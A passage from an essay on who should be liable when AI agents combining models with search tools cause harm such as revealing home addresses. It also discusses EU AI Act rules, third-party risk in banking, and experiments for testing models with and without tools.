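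Few providers have a reason to run such a test. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the AI Act doesn't treat a company that only supplies a tool as a provider of a model or an AI system. The Act relies mainly on contracts between tool suppliers and the makers of high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all its terms and instructions. A chatbot whose provider does that could fall outside the rules on these contracts too.

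### When the parts belong to different companies

Suppose an app combines one company's model with another company's search engine, and it gives a user a stranger's home address. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that whoever controls the layer that failed should be liable. The model's developer would be liable if the model ignored the app's instruction not to look for addresses, the search company if its engine returned a page the company had agreed to remove, and the app's maker if the app had switched on a people-search tool without any checks.

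Often, though, every part works as intended. The search engine returns a public page, the model answers the question and the app does what its customers pay for, so each company can truthfully say that its own part worked. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many-hands problem", and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that no single company in the chain has a complete picture of the system.

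*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the main duty on the agent's maker, including for harm to third parties. This seems the best default, because the maker chooses which tools to combine and is usually best placed to see both the requests and the results. The paper also holds that accepting the terms makes users responsible for safe use. That doesn't help much here, because the user may be a stalker whose victim never accepted any terms.

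The app's maker may also be a small firm that knows little about the model. Gardhouse and colleagues note that model developers usually have more expertise, and that American software companies have sometimes passed risks on to users who couldn't control them. A fair arrangement would at least require the model developer to share its results from tests with and without tools. New laws in California and New York put their heaviest duties on large developers of frontier models. Such laws can miss a capable agent from a small company, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out.

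Developers can sometimes avoid liability for harm they could not have foreseen. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) calls foreseeability a basic limit on legal liability in most cases. By late 2026, a developer could hardly claim that it didn't expect anyone to connect its model to a search engine, though it could more plausibly claim this about an obscure database.

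Banks already face a similar problem with outside technology suppliers, and EU rules keep the bank responsible for the services it buys. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) cites 3,383 major technology incidents that EU financial supervisors reported for 2025. The supervisors attributed 29% of them to third parties. The paper proposes a layer of software between an agent and its tools that checks whether each request is authorised and controls what information the tool receives. An app's maker could use this to block face searches. But if the software checked each request separately, it could still allow a series of searches that each look harmless.

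### Where the four answers really differ

People disagree partly because they have different decisions in mind. A company about to publish a model's weights has to assess the model while guessing which tools others will connect to it, whereas an app's maker knows which tools it has switched on. People also disagree about facts, and experiments or better records could settle those disagreements.

The case for testing models alone would be much stronger if scores without tools predicted scores with them. Researchers could check this by running 20 or 30 models both ways on the same people and comparing the rankings. If the rankings closely agreed, that would justify using the cheaper test without tools, at least for ranking new models. The few results so far suggest that scores without tools don't predict scores with them.

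The case for testing a model with its tools depends heavily on whether a short test plan can find the most dangerous set of tools. Somebody could check this by testing all 1,023 sets once. If some odd combination of three tools proved far more dangerous than anything the 11-test plan found, testing before release would look much less reliable, and monitoring after release would matter more.

The value of assessing deployments depends on which systems offenders use. Grok and Meta AI are public products whose owners could change them, but journalists can test such products far more easily than they can observe a stalker running an open-weight model at home. If police and fraud investigators recorded which systems offenders had used and found that most were private, better safeguards on public products would protect few victims.

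Restricting data sources works only if agents can't easily find the same facts elsewhere. Researchers could test this by giving an agent the same list of volunteers' names twice, with and without results from data brokers, and counting how many current addresses it finds each time. If the number barely fell without the brokers, restricting them would achieve little.
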